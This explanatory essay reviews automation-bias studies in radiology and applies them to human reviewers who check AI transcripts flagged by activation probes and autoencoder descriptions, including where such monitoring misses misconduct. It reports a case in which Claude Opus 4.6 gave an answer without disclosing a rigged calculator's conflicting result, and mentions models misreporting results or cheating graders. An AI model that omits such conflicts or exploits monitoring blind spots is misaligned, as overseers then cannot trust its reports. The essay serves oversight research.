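In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from England's breast screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial deep-learning system made by Lunit. The system marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

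The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong:

| | AI marked it | AI did not mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 26 | 14 |
| No cancer | 14 | 6 |

For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers found to five or six.

Readers also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second on these images, 0.44, down from 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers missed the cancers because they searched less. That may be right, but a 6% fall in fixation rate is small beside the loss of almost half the detections. Some readers may well have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because it wasn't marked, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected of their readers.

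The AI's wrong marks made readers less likely to recall healthy women, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. On the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, which means the typical reader recalled 11 of them without AI and eight or nine with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the 10 readers saw something suspicious without AI, but only two did with the AI's three marks on it. The marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and readers may have found such low numbers reassuring.

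Taib and colleagues conclude that readers can dismiss wrong marks but struggle when the AI misses a cancer, so makers should set thresholds to miss as few cancers as possible. They also ask makers not to increase the number of marks, since the median reading time was 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds for those with none. Doing both is hard without a better detector, because a lower threshold produces more marks.

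Readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which could also explain why they found fewer of the missed cancers and cleared more of the wrongly marked women. All 10 used the AI in that round, so the change could have come from the AI, from seeing the cases again, or from both. Sensitivity for the 26 correctly marked cancers would help test this explanation, because a general reluctance to recall should lower it and reliance on the marks should not.

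The study was a pilot. It included only six healthy women whom the AI had correctly left unmarked, tested one company's software, and used readers with little experience with AI. With more practice, the readers might have learned to doubt the AI when it marked nothing, or they might have come to trust it more. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, quoted by Hall, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software may overlook a drop in its performance after an update.

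A week after this study appeared, the same journal published one in which AI helped general radiologists find more cancers, bringing their number closer to that of breast specialists. Both findings could be true of the same product, although Pesapane presents them as pointing in opposite directions in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* The 32-point fall applies only to cancers that the AI misses, so its effect on the total depends on how many it misses.

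### The break-even sum

Let s be the share of all real problems that the detector flags. Readers with the aid catch a share a of the flagged problems and b of the unflagged ones. Without the aid, they would catch u₁ and u₀ of the same two groups. (In the earlier sum, s covered only the cancers a radiologist would miss, and a was the share of useful marks she accepted.) The totals are then:

with the aid: sa + (1 − s)b

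without the aid: su₁ + (1 − s)u₀

The aid raises total detection only if its gains on flagged problems exceed its losses on unflagged ones:

s(a − u₁) > (1 − s)(u₀ − b)

If a is larger than u₁ and u₀ is larger than b, the detector breaks even at:

s = (u₀ − b) / ((a − u₁) + (u₀ − b))

Taib and colleagues measured u₀ = 0.71 and b = 0.39. If we assume that readers would catch 75% of the flagged problems on their own and 90% with the flags, the detector lowers the chance of catching each unflagged problem by 0.32 (u₀ − b) and raises the chance of catching each flagged one by 0.15. It must therefore flag more than 0.32 / 0.47, or about 68%, of problems to help overall.

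A detector that flagged 90% of problems would help a good deal. Of 100 problems, readers would catch 13 or 14 more of the 90 flagged ones than they would without it, and about three fewer of the other 10. If it flagged only 50%, they would catch seven or eight more of the flagged problems and 16 fewer of the rest.

The break-even point depends as much on the assumed gain as on the measured loss. It would be 86% if flags raised detection of flagged problems by five points instead of 15, and 56% if they raised detection by 25 points.

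The older studies allow the same calculation with all four values measured. Alberdi's two kinds of unflagged cancer, those with no marks and those with marks only in the wrong place, count together here:

| | a | u₁ | u₀ | b | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, with a and u₁ assumed | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 68% |
| Taplin's radiologists, from Patient Care | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.374 | 0.301 | 95% |
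| Alberdi and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.39 | None |

Taplin's radiologists did only seven points worse on unmarked cancers, but they gained almost nothing on marked ones, so even that small loss was hard to offset. In Alberdi's data, readers with CAD did worse on marked cancers as well, so no detector could have offset the loss. Differences between the two groups of readers may explain the worse results on marked cancers.

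The sum also treats b as fixed when s changes, which is probably too simple. People who use a better detector have more reason to trust it when it flags nothing, so b may fall as s rises. The sum covers only detection, so a detector that falls short of the break-even point might still be worth having if it saved enough time or prevented enough false recalls.

### Transcripts that nobody flags

Suppose reviewers at an AI company already read every transcript from a small, sensitive project, and the company adds a probe that flags 43% of the bad ones. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught that share of high-stakes conversations. If the reviewers responded as in the 68% example, then out of 100 bad transcripts they would catch about six more of the 43 flagged ones and about 18 fewer of the 57 unflagged ones. The total they caught would fall from about 73 to about 61. No experiment has shown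 that transcript reviewers respond this way, so the example only illustrates what could happen if they do.

Most pipelines show reviewers only the flagged cases, so nobody looks at the rest and b is zero. With the same probe, reviewers would catch about 39 of the 100 bad transcripts and none of the 57 that the probe missed. They would catch far more if they read every transcript, but if they could read only a random 1%, they would catch fewer than one on average.

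When b is zero, even perfect reviewers would catch only 43 of the 100, because they can't make up for the detector's misses. Every automatic filter between the detector and the reviewer lowers this maximum. If a detector flags 80% of bad transcripts and a second model forwards 80% of those to reviewers, the reviewers can catch at most 64% of the bad transcripts.

Reviewers also learn little from the flags about what they are missing. A month with few flags might mean that the model behaved well or that the detector had stopped working, and Alberdi's readers did not reliably notice the difference even with every film in front of them. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of its own cases. A probe needs such tests at least as much, because it depends on the activations of one model, which change when the company retrains it. The company could also have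 people check a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

Reviewers can also miss misconduct in a flagged transcript if the detector highlights the wrong part. When CAD marked the wrong part of a mammogram, readers using it caught 53% of the cancers, compared with 66% for readers without it. Similarly, a reviewer might check a highlighted command in a long transcript, see that it is harmless, and close the transcript before reaching the place where the model misreports its results.

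When reviewers do see every transcript, the design of the display could affect how much they miss. A tool that prints a risk score beside every transcript explicitly clears most of them, much like the label "Cancer Absent" on a mammogram. If Patterson and Kunar's result carries over from beginners looking at images to professionals reading text, reviewers would miss less with a tool that showed a message only on the transcripts it flagged.

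## How far do wrong flags and explanations mislead readers?

A detector can also mislead people by flagging something harmless, though experimental results differ on how much harm this does. In one experiment, radiologists usually gave the wrong rating when a supposed AI suggested it. But the readers studied by Taib and colleagues recalled fewer healthy women after seeing the software's wrong marks. The reasons for this difference matter for model internals, where a flag may come with a label that sounds accusatory.

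### Ratings that were wrong on purpose

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale whose main categories run from 1 (a normal breast) to 5 (very probably cancer). For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

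| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, an inexperienced radiologist typically got two or three right, and a very experienced one got five or six.

A suggestion that is too high is the closest equivalent of a false flag, and experience made a larger difference with these suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 on a measure of how far they followed them, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. Suggestions that were too low may therefore account for much of the very experienced group's loss. That would make this group more like Taib's readers, who resisted wrong marks but missed cancers that the software had not marked.

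The gap between the two columns overstates the harm, because it also includes the help from correct suggestions. If a radiologist would rate 60% of mammograms correctly alone, 80% with correct suggestions and 20% with wrong ones, the wrong suggestions lowered her accuracy by 40 percentage points, not 60. A radiologist can also choose the wrong category and still make the right decision. If she puts a harmless cyst in category 1 instead of category 2, she still sends the woman home. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to practice.

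A later experiment found less deference. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms with ratings from a working AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. When the radiologists saw an altered rating before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they saw it afterwards, they switched to it from a correct first opinion in 61 of 180.

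The results differ partly because the studies counted errors differently. Pesapane's team counted only the readings in which the radiologist adopted the AI's error, while Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating, including mistakes the radiologists might have made without the AI.

### Why some readers resist wrong flags

Taib's readers saw marks on particular places, which a radiologist can examine and judge for herself. A category for the whole mammogram gives her less to check. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because the readers in Dratsch's experiment also had more than a category. A picture of their interface, published by the medical-imaging magazine ITN (2023), includes a heatmap, a coloured overlay that highlights parts of the image.

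Marks on places can also mislead people badly. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked suspected aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. Some of its marks were on harmless variations in the blood vessels. The table gives the number of readings in which the reader called such a scan unremarkable:

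| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Marking a location seems safe only for readers who know enough to reject a wrong mark. Each group probably had only three people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the pattern fits Taib's readers, half of whom had at least 14 years' experience.

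The choice of cases in Taib's study probably matters as much. Without AI, the typical reader already recalled about 11 of the 14 women whom the software wrongly marked, so with AI that reader's false recalls in this group could rise by only about three but could fall by about 11. These women's mammograms evidently looked suspicious to people as well as to the software, so the study had little chance of detecting recalls caused by false marks. In the aneurysm study, readers without AI cleared roughly 60% of the scans, so there were many scans on which false marks could mislead them.

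Low confidence scores may also have helped, because the software showed marks that scored as low as 10 out of 100. Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall, suggest that readers reviewed false marks more quickly and superficially. The readers' pauses on these cases shortened only from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, too small a change to explain much.

The two groups of readers also had different experiences of the tool's mistakes. Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions. Taib's readers had no such introduction, and the software was wrong on 28 of their 60 cases. Some of those errors may have been obvious enough to make them wary of its marks, but evidently not wary when it marked nothing.

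### Telling people that the aid makes mistakes

A warning might replace that experience. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested this on people with no medical training after teaching them to recognise a few masses. In the first experiment, 40 volunteers each searched 400 mammograms, half of which contained a mass. A red box correctly marked 60% of the masses, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box. A quarter of the images without a mass also had a box.

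Half the volunteers read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. The other half read a mild warning that the boxes could make them miss one, but it had no effect.

In the second experiment, Kunar and Watson strengthened the messages and told people to use the boxes or to ignore them. Volunteers who got the strong warning raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer masses when the boxes were wrong, and they still benefited when the boxes were right. The third experiment repeated this with a mass in only 10% of the images. The strong warning again reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses.

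The warning may not account for the whole effect. The warned volunteers were compared with others who had heard the aid praised, and the praise may have made that second group rely on the aid more. The boxes were also far more reliable than older CAD's marks. In the first experiment, 120 of the 210 boxes were on a mass.

The third experiment is the most relevant to reviewers looking for rare misconduct, although its 10% prevalence is far higher than that of cancer in screening. If its result carries over, a firm warning about the detector would lead reviewers to wrongly report fewer harmless transcripts, but it wouldn't help them find the bad ones. Small print under the flag would probably not reduce wrong reports or help reviewers find misconduct.

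### Boxes, similar cases and heatmaps

An explanation could protect people better than a warning because it gives them something to check. In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere tested two kinds of explanation on 220 American doctors, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor read eight chest X-rays with advice from a tool that supposedly performed about as well as experts. Radiologists had in fact prepared the advice, which was right on six of each doctor's X-rays and wrong on two.

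Some doctors saw boxes around the regions meant to support the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition beside the patient's, with a note that the tool had found the two similar.

| | Boxes on the X-ray | Similar example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses, advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on the advice, advice right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
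| Average time on the advice, advice wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes helped more than the other explanation when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, and the small difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The experiment included relatively few cases of wrong advice, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

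The researchers also measured how quickly doctors came to agree with the advice, which they called simple trust. Boxes raised simple trust even when the advice was wrong, and the researchers warned that pointing to a region could encourage undue trust. The worry is reasonable, but doctors in the two groups reached the wrong diagnosis about equally often. Because the measure divides agreement by time, the increase may mostly reflect the fact that a box takes less time to look at than a second X-ray.

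Wrong advice misled more of the doctors in some cases than in others. When the tool labeled a normal X-ray as pneumonia, 39 of 56 doctors failed to call it normal. When it labeled a real pneumonia as congestion in the lung's blood vessels, 21 of 45 failed to make the right diagnosis. The tool's stated confidence, which varied at random between 65% and 94%, had no clear effect on how useful the doctors found the advice. They may have treated any score in that range as confident, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from scores as low as Taib's.

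All the wrong advice in the experiment came with an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations made the errors more persuasive. Pesapane's experiment tested wrong ratings both with and without explanations. In its last round, the radiologists saw the AI's ratings with heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced the AI. They followed 32 of 180 altered ratings shown before their own decision, down from 65 without heatmaps, and gave up a correct first opinion in 31 of 180 readings, down from 61.

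The heatmaps may not account for all of the improvement. The radiologists always saw them last, after reading the same mammograms twice, and by then some may have learned to distrust the ratings. With only six readers, one or two becoming more sceptical could have changed the result noticeably.

The source of the explanations may matter more than their form. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples to fit the advice, including the wrong advice. Pesapane's heatmaps came from a real AI whose ratings the researchers had altered. If the researchers left the heatmaps unchanged, a reader could have noticed that the heatmap didn't support a raised rating. Readers have a chance to catch an error when an explanation can conflict with the advice, but an explanation made to support the advice mainly makes it more convincing. Neither experiment tested this directly.

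Pesapane is still cautious about heatmaps, and teaches trainees that a heatmap shows where an AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Other evidence suggests that explanations change little. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment, led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan, in which a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them.

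Explanations in words are closer to what a reviewer of model internals might see. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared several formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). According to HealthManagement's summary, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists performed best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, and they were also better at judging when to rely on it. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Unlike step-by-step reasoning, a list doesn't show the steps where a reader could find an error.

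### How reliable are the words?

The flag a reviewer sees may come with a feature label or a sentence from a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders made false claims at a substantial rate and that further training did not reduce that rate.

To study the false claims, they ran the Claude Opus 4.6 version on ordinary text, where anyone can check a claim against the text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the checkable claims and judged each one. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, a description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Most of the false claims were similarly related to the subject, which makes them harder to spot than nonsense.

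The researchers tried two ways of telling true claims from false ones. First, they deleted a claim and measured how much worse the second half of the autoencoder became at rebuilding the activations. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. Second, they compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens of a passage and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

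Recurrence is weaker evidence for an accusation that is rarely true. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 80% of true claims recur and 40% of false ones do. If 60% of all claims are true, then 75% of the recurring ones are true. But if only one accusation of manipulation in 100 is true, then only about 2% of the recurring accusations are true. Neighbouring descriptions also come from the same network, so its mistakes may well recur too.

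Both checks also apply only to claims about the text. A reviewer mostly wants to know whether claims about the model's thinking are true, and there is usually no passage to check those against. Researchers have to test them in other ways, such as changing the activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted the difference into a change in the activations and applied it. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is good evidence that some descriptions capture something the model uses, but it doesn't show that every sentence in a description is true.

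Readers need to be careful with the wording of the autoencoder's descriptions, which may read like reports of thoughts partly because its first training examples did. Those examples were summaries by another Claude model, which the researchers had asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" as it read a text. The researchers acknowledge that this request is leading and introduces unknown biases.

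In one case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The description of its activations at that answer referred to deception, which could easily have misled a reviewer into thinking the model had planned to lie.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the references to deception appeared only at the answer, not in the tokens before it. They concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied mainly on that result. This explains where the number came from, but is weaker evidence about why the model did not mention the calculator.

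Feature labels can also mislead readers, because they are based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Suppose someone labels a feature "strategic manipulation" after reading the top 20 texts out of a million. A threshold at the 99th percentile would flag about 10,000 of the million. The label could fit all 20 and still be wrong for most of the 10,000 if, at lower strengths, the feature also responds to, say, any plan for getting around an obstacle. A useful error rate for labels would therefore have to be measured on texts near the threshold, where most flags occur.

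Agreement between the two methods is only partly reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that features generally supported their autoencoder's descriptions, though the descriptions were often more specific than the features. But this comparison assumes the features are labeled correctly, so it can't reveal a wrong label. A feature for dishonesty in general would also seem to support the much more specific claim that a model is planning to cheat its grader.

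### An accusation or a number

Reviewers will probably report innocent transcripts more often when a flag comes with a written accusation than when it comes with only a score. A label such as "strategic manipulation" gives them an interpretation before they have formed their own, and they can easily read ambiguous behaviour, such as searching a computer's files, as fitting it. A reviewer can't inspect a motive the way a radiologist inspects a marked patch of tissue, and the transcript may contain nothing that would refute the label.

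The prediction is a fairly weak inference. None of the radiology experiments compared an accusation in words with a number, and *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the idea that fluent language worsens automation bias as plausible but untested. The results for step-by-step reasoning suggest some words could even help. If a description includes "the grader likely won't care", the reviewer can at least check whether the model broke a rule at that point. The effect should be strongest for short labels about motives and weakest for claims the reviewer can check against the transcript.

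Bare scores can also mislead. Pesapane warns trainees that an output of 87 doesn't mean an 87% chance of cancer. A reviewer could similarly read a feature in the "99th percentile" as "99% likely", and could then find the score as convincing as an accusation. But in the earlier example of a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, fewer than one flag in 1,000 was correct.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this by giving reviewers the same transcripts, some containing real misconduct, with a score, a label or a full sentence assigned at random. If the words led reviewers to report more transcripts both with and without misconduct, they would only have made reviewers more willing to report, much as CAD seems to have made the radiologists in Nishikawa's study more willing to recall patients.

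## Do skill, experience and incentives change the response?

Warnings and explanations affect some readers more than others, so an average can hide opposite effects. This may have happened in the British trial with 50 readers, where the ImageChecker's marks made no significant difference on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial's data in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* and concluded that CAD had helped weaker readers find easier cancers but hindered the strongest readers on harder ones.

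### Opposite effects in one average

In this invented example, ten readers look for the same 20 cancers:

| Cancers found | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 8 weaker readers | 12 | 13 |
| Each of 2 stronger readers | 17 | 13 |
| All ten readers together | 130 | 130 |

The total is the same, although every reader's result has changed. The stronger readers have lost their whole advantage.

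Povyakalo and colleagues looked for such a pattern in the trial. They scored each reader's skill as the share of cancers she recalled without CAD minus the share of healthy women she recalled. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They then estimated how CAD changed the chance of finding a cancer at each combination of skill and difficulty, and used the results to divide the readers and the cancers into groups.

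| | Share of 45 easier cancers | Share of 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Six strongest readers found, without CAD | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| Other 44 readers found, without CAD | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| Software marked correctly | 82.2% | 26.7% |

With CAD, the 44 readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, or about 32 extra detections in 1,980 readings. The six strongest readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the harder cancers, or about 13 fewer detections in 90 readings. With CAD, these six found about 26% of the harder cancers, slightly less than the other readers had found without it.

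The last row of the table suggests why. The software marked only four of the 15 harder cancers. The strongest readers could find some of the other 11 by themselves, so they had more correct detections to lose if a missing mark reassured them.

This is still weak evidence about strong readers in general. The group had only six people, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were largest. They also ranked the readers by their unaided results on the same films, so some of the top six had probably been lucky and would have done worse on a second reading even without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because a reader's skill score was not significantly related to the share of cancers she had found unaided. But the p-value was 0.08, so a relationship may well exist.

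### Experience is a poor guide

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this kind of luck can distort the results. In the study, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung, with and without an AI's estimates. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from an expert panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

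When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, the AI seemed to help the weakest radiologists most. But if a radiologist happens to misjudge an X-ray badly, she will probably do better the next time she sees it, and that improvement looks like a benefit of the AI. When they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer significant.

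The AI's effect varied between radiologists, from lowering one's error by 1.4 points to raising another's by 1.3. Without the AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Some of the variation in the AI's effect is noise, but even after a correction for it, the average error fell by 0.47 points for the half who did better with the AI and rose by 0.36 for the other half.

Yu and colleagues used radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools to divide them into a group predicted to gain more and a group predicted to gain less. The group predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points, while the other gained 0.09.

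The more experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were better at resisting the AI's wrong suggestions. This need not contradict Yu's results, because a radiologist who resists advice avoids the AI's mistakes but also loses its help, and Yu's averages include both effects.

Research on breast imaging hasn't identified a group that reliably benefits either. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, Jung, Kang and colleagues (2014) gave 100 mammograms to seven breast specialists and 13 trainees. Older CAD raised sensitivity by about three percentage points in both groups. Specificity rose among the specialists and fell among the trainees, but none of these changes was statistically significant. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of newer systems, found no significant improvement for junior or senior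 radiologists.

How well a radiologist judges her own accuracy may be more informative. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) compared average confidence with how often each radiologist was right, using data on 227 radiologists, including those Yu and colleagues had studied. Radiologists whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more from the AI than others of similar accuracy. When confidence was equally well matched, the less accurate radiologists gained more.

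The result makes sense, because someone who knows when she is likely to be wrong should also know when to take advice. But a typical difference between radiologists in how well their confidence matched their accuracy corresponded to only about half a percentage point of accuracy. Neither relationship was significant when Martin analyzed only a group of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu's. An employer couldn't safely choose reviewers on this basis alone.

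### Too little weight on the AI

These data come from an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023). Each of the 227 radiologists judged some X-rays with the AI's probabilities and some without, and saw the patient's clinical history for about half. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the judgement of five chest specialists.

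When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. The AI made them more accurate when it was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

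log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI gives a particular score to patients who have the condition than to those who don't. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d equal to 1, provided the ratio accounted for what she already knew. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, which means radiologists gave nearly full weight to their own opinion and about a quarter of the proper weight to the AI. When a score should have led them to multiply the odds of disease by 16, they multiplied the odds by only about two.

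Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists had taken a short course on the AI and seen 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those who answered a survey afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Ignorance about the AI or open distrust of it therefore probably doesn't explain why they gave its output so little weight.

In the model that fitted the data best, radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made them worse, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, only not far enough.

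### Two opinions about the same shadow

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are ill. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow in 160 of the ill patients and 160 of the healthy ones, so a patient with a shadow has a 50% chance of being ill. An AI examines the same X-rays and gives some of them a middling score:

| Patients with a middling score | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
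| Radiologist sees a shadow | 40 of 160 | 80 of 160 |
| Radiologist sees no shadow | 20 of 40 | 40 of 640 |
| All patients | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

Overall, ill patients are twice as likely as healthy ones to get a middling score. A radiologist who treats the score as independent evidence will therefore double the odds that a patient with a shadow is ill, from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises her estimate from 50% to 67%. But only 40 of the 120 patients with both a shadow and a middling score are ill, so the score should have lowered her estimate to 33%.

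For a patient chosen at random, a middling AI score is a bad sign because most healthy patients score low. If the radiologist has already seen a shadow, the same score is reassuring because the AI usually gives real disease a higher score.

Underweighting makes the error smaller. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of two, so her estimate rises only to 54%, but it should have fallen. On average, the real radiologists also raised their estimates when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, where correctly combining the two opinions would have lowered them.

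Agarwal and colleagues had to infer this mistake by comparing a few models of how people update their beliefs, and they had not specified those models in advance. The evidence for harm from uncertain scores is firmer, because they observed that harm directly.

A reviewer could make the same mistake with a flag from a model's internals. Suppose she is suspicious of a file search, and a probe gives the transcript a score just above its threshold. If the probe is responding to the words of the search, the search and the score are only one piece of evidence. A borderline score might even count against misconduct if real cheating usually scores much higher. But the probe could add a great deal if it has detected something that never appears in the text, and she can't tell from the score alone whether it has.

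### Trusting the machine too much and too little

Radiologists trusted AI too much in one experiment and too little in another. Dratsch's radiologists usually gave the wrong rating after a wrong suggestion, whereas Agarwal's gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people learn from AI recommendations, also found evidence that people give them too little weight.

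Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. People who give an AI too little weight overall can still make serious mistakes by following it. In Yu's data, when the AI's probability was more than 80 points from the experts', the radiologists' error rose by about 17 points. Such large AI errors were rare, so an experiment that makes many suggestions wrong will show much more of this harm than one that uses the AI's ordinary output.

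The display probably matters too. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single category on the same scale they used for their own answer, so they could adopt it directly. Agarwal's saw a list of probabilities and moved a slider for each finding. Older CAD encouraged distrust by giving radiologists hundreds of false marks for every useful one.

Transcript reviewers may give too little weight to a probe's flag after dismissing many false ones, or too much weight to a definite verdict from a tool that has recently been right.

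### What training changed

*Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2012) tested whether feedback helps readers recognise the computer's correct marks. Five trainees and one experienced radiologist read 140 chest X-rays in four sets of 35. Of the 140, 56 showed a single nodule, a small round spot that can be an early cancer. After each set, a researcher went through every case with the reader, showing which marks were right and how the reader had responded.

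The readers dismissed 16 correct marks in the first two sets and 16 in the last two. The number of false marks they accepted fell from ten to six, but this could have been chance. Of the 32 correct marks they dismissed, 25 were on nodules that were hard to see. A reader who learns from feedback that she was wrong about a faint spot may still find the next one just as hard to recognise.

Longer training may work better. De Boo and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers' sensitivity and specificity both improved after four weeks. In Jung's study, CAD raised sensitivity from 75% to 80% among trainees with at least a month of breast-imaging experience and made no difference among those with none. The two groups had seven and six people, and the experience was in reading mammograms generally, so the result is weak evidence about training with CAD in particular.

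The study, with six readers and 140 cases, is also too small to rule out a modest benefit from short feedback, but it is a reason not to expect a brief course on false flags to fix the problem.

### Working without the aid afterwards

Regular use of an aid may also change how people perform without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the large bowel). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination.

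The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the fall and suspected that over-reliance on AI had partly caused it. But in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

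One reason for that caution is that the patients in the second period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The doctors also seem to have been busier, since the study counted 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths even if they had lost no skill.

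The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. The missed growths may therefore have been mostly less important ones. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which using AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

The doctors may have begun to search less carefully, which would be easier to reverse than forgetting how to recognise an adenoma. Forgetting within three months also seems unlikely for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, presents that study as a reassuring sign that doctors keep learning while they use such systems.

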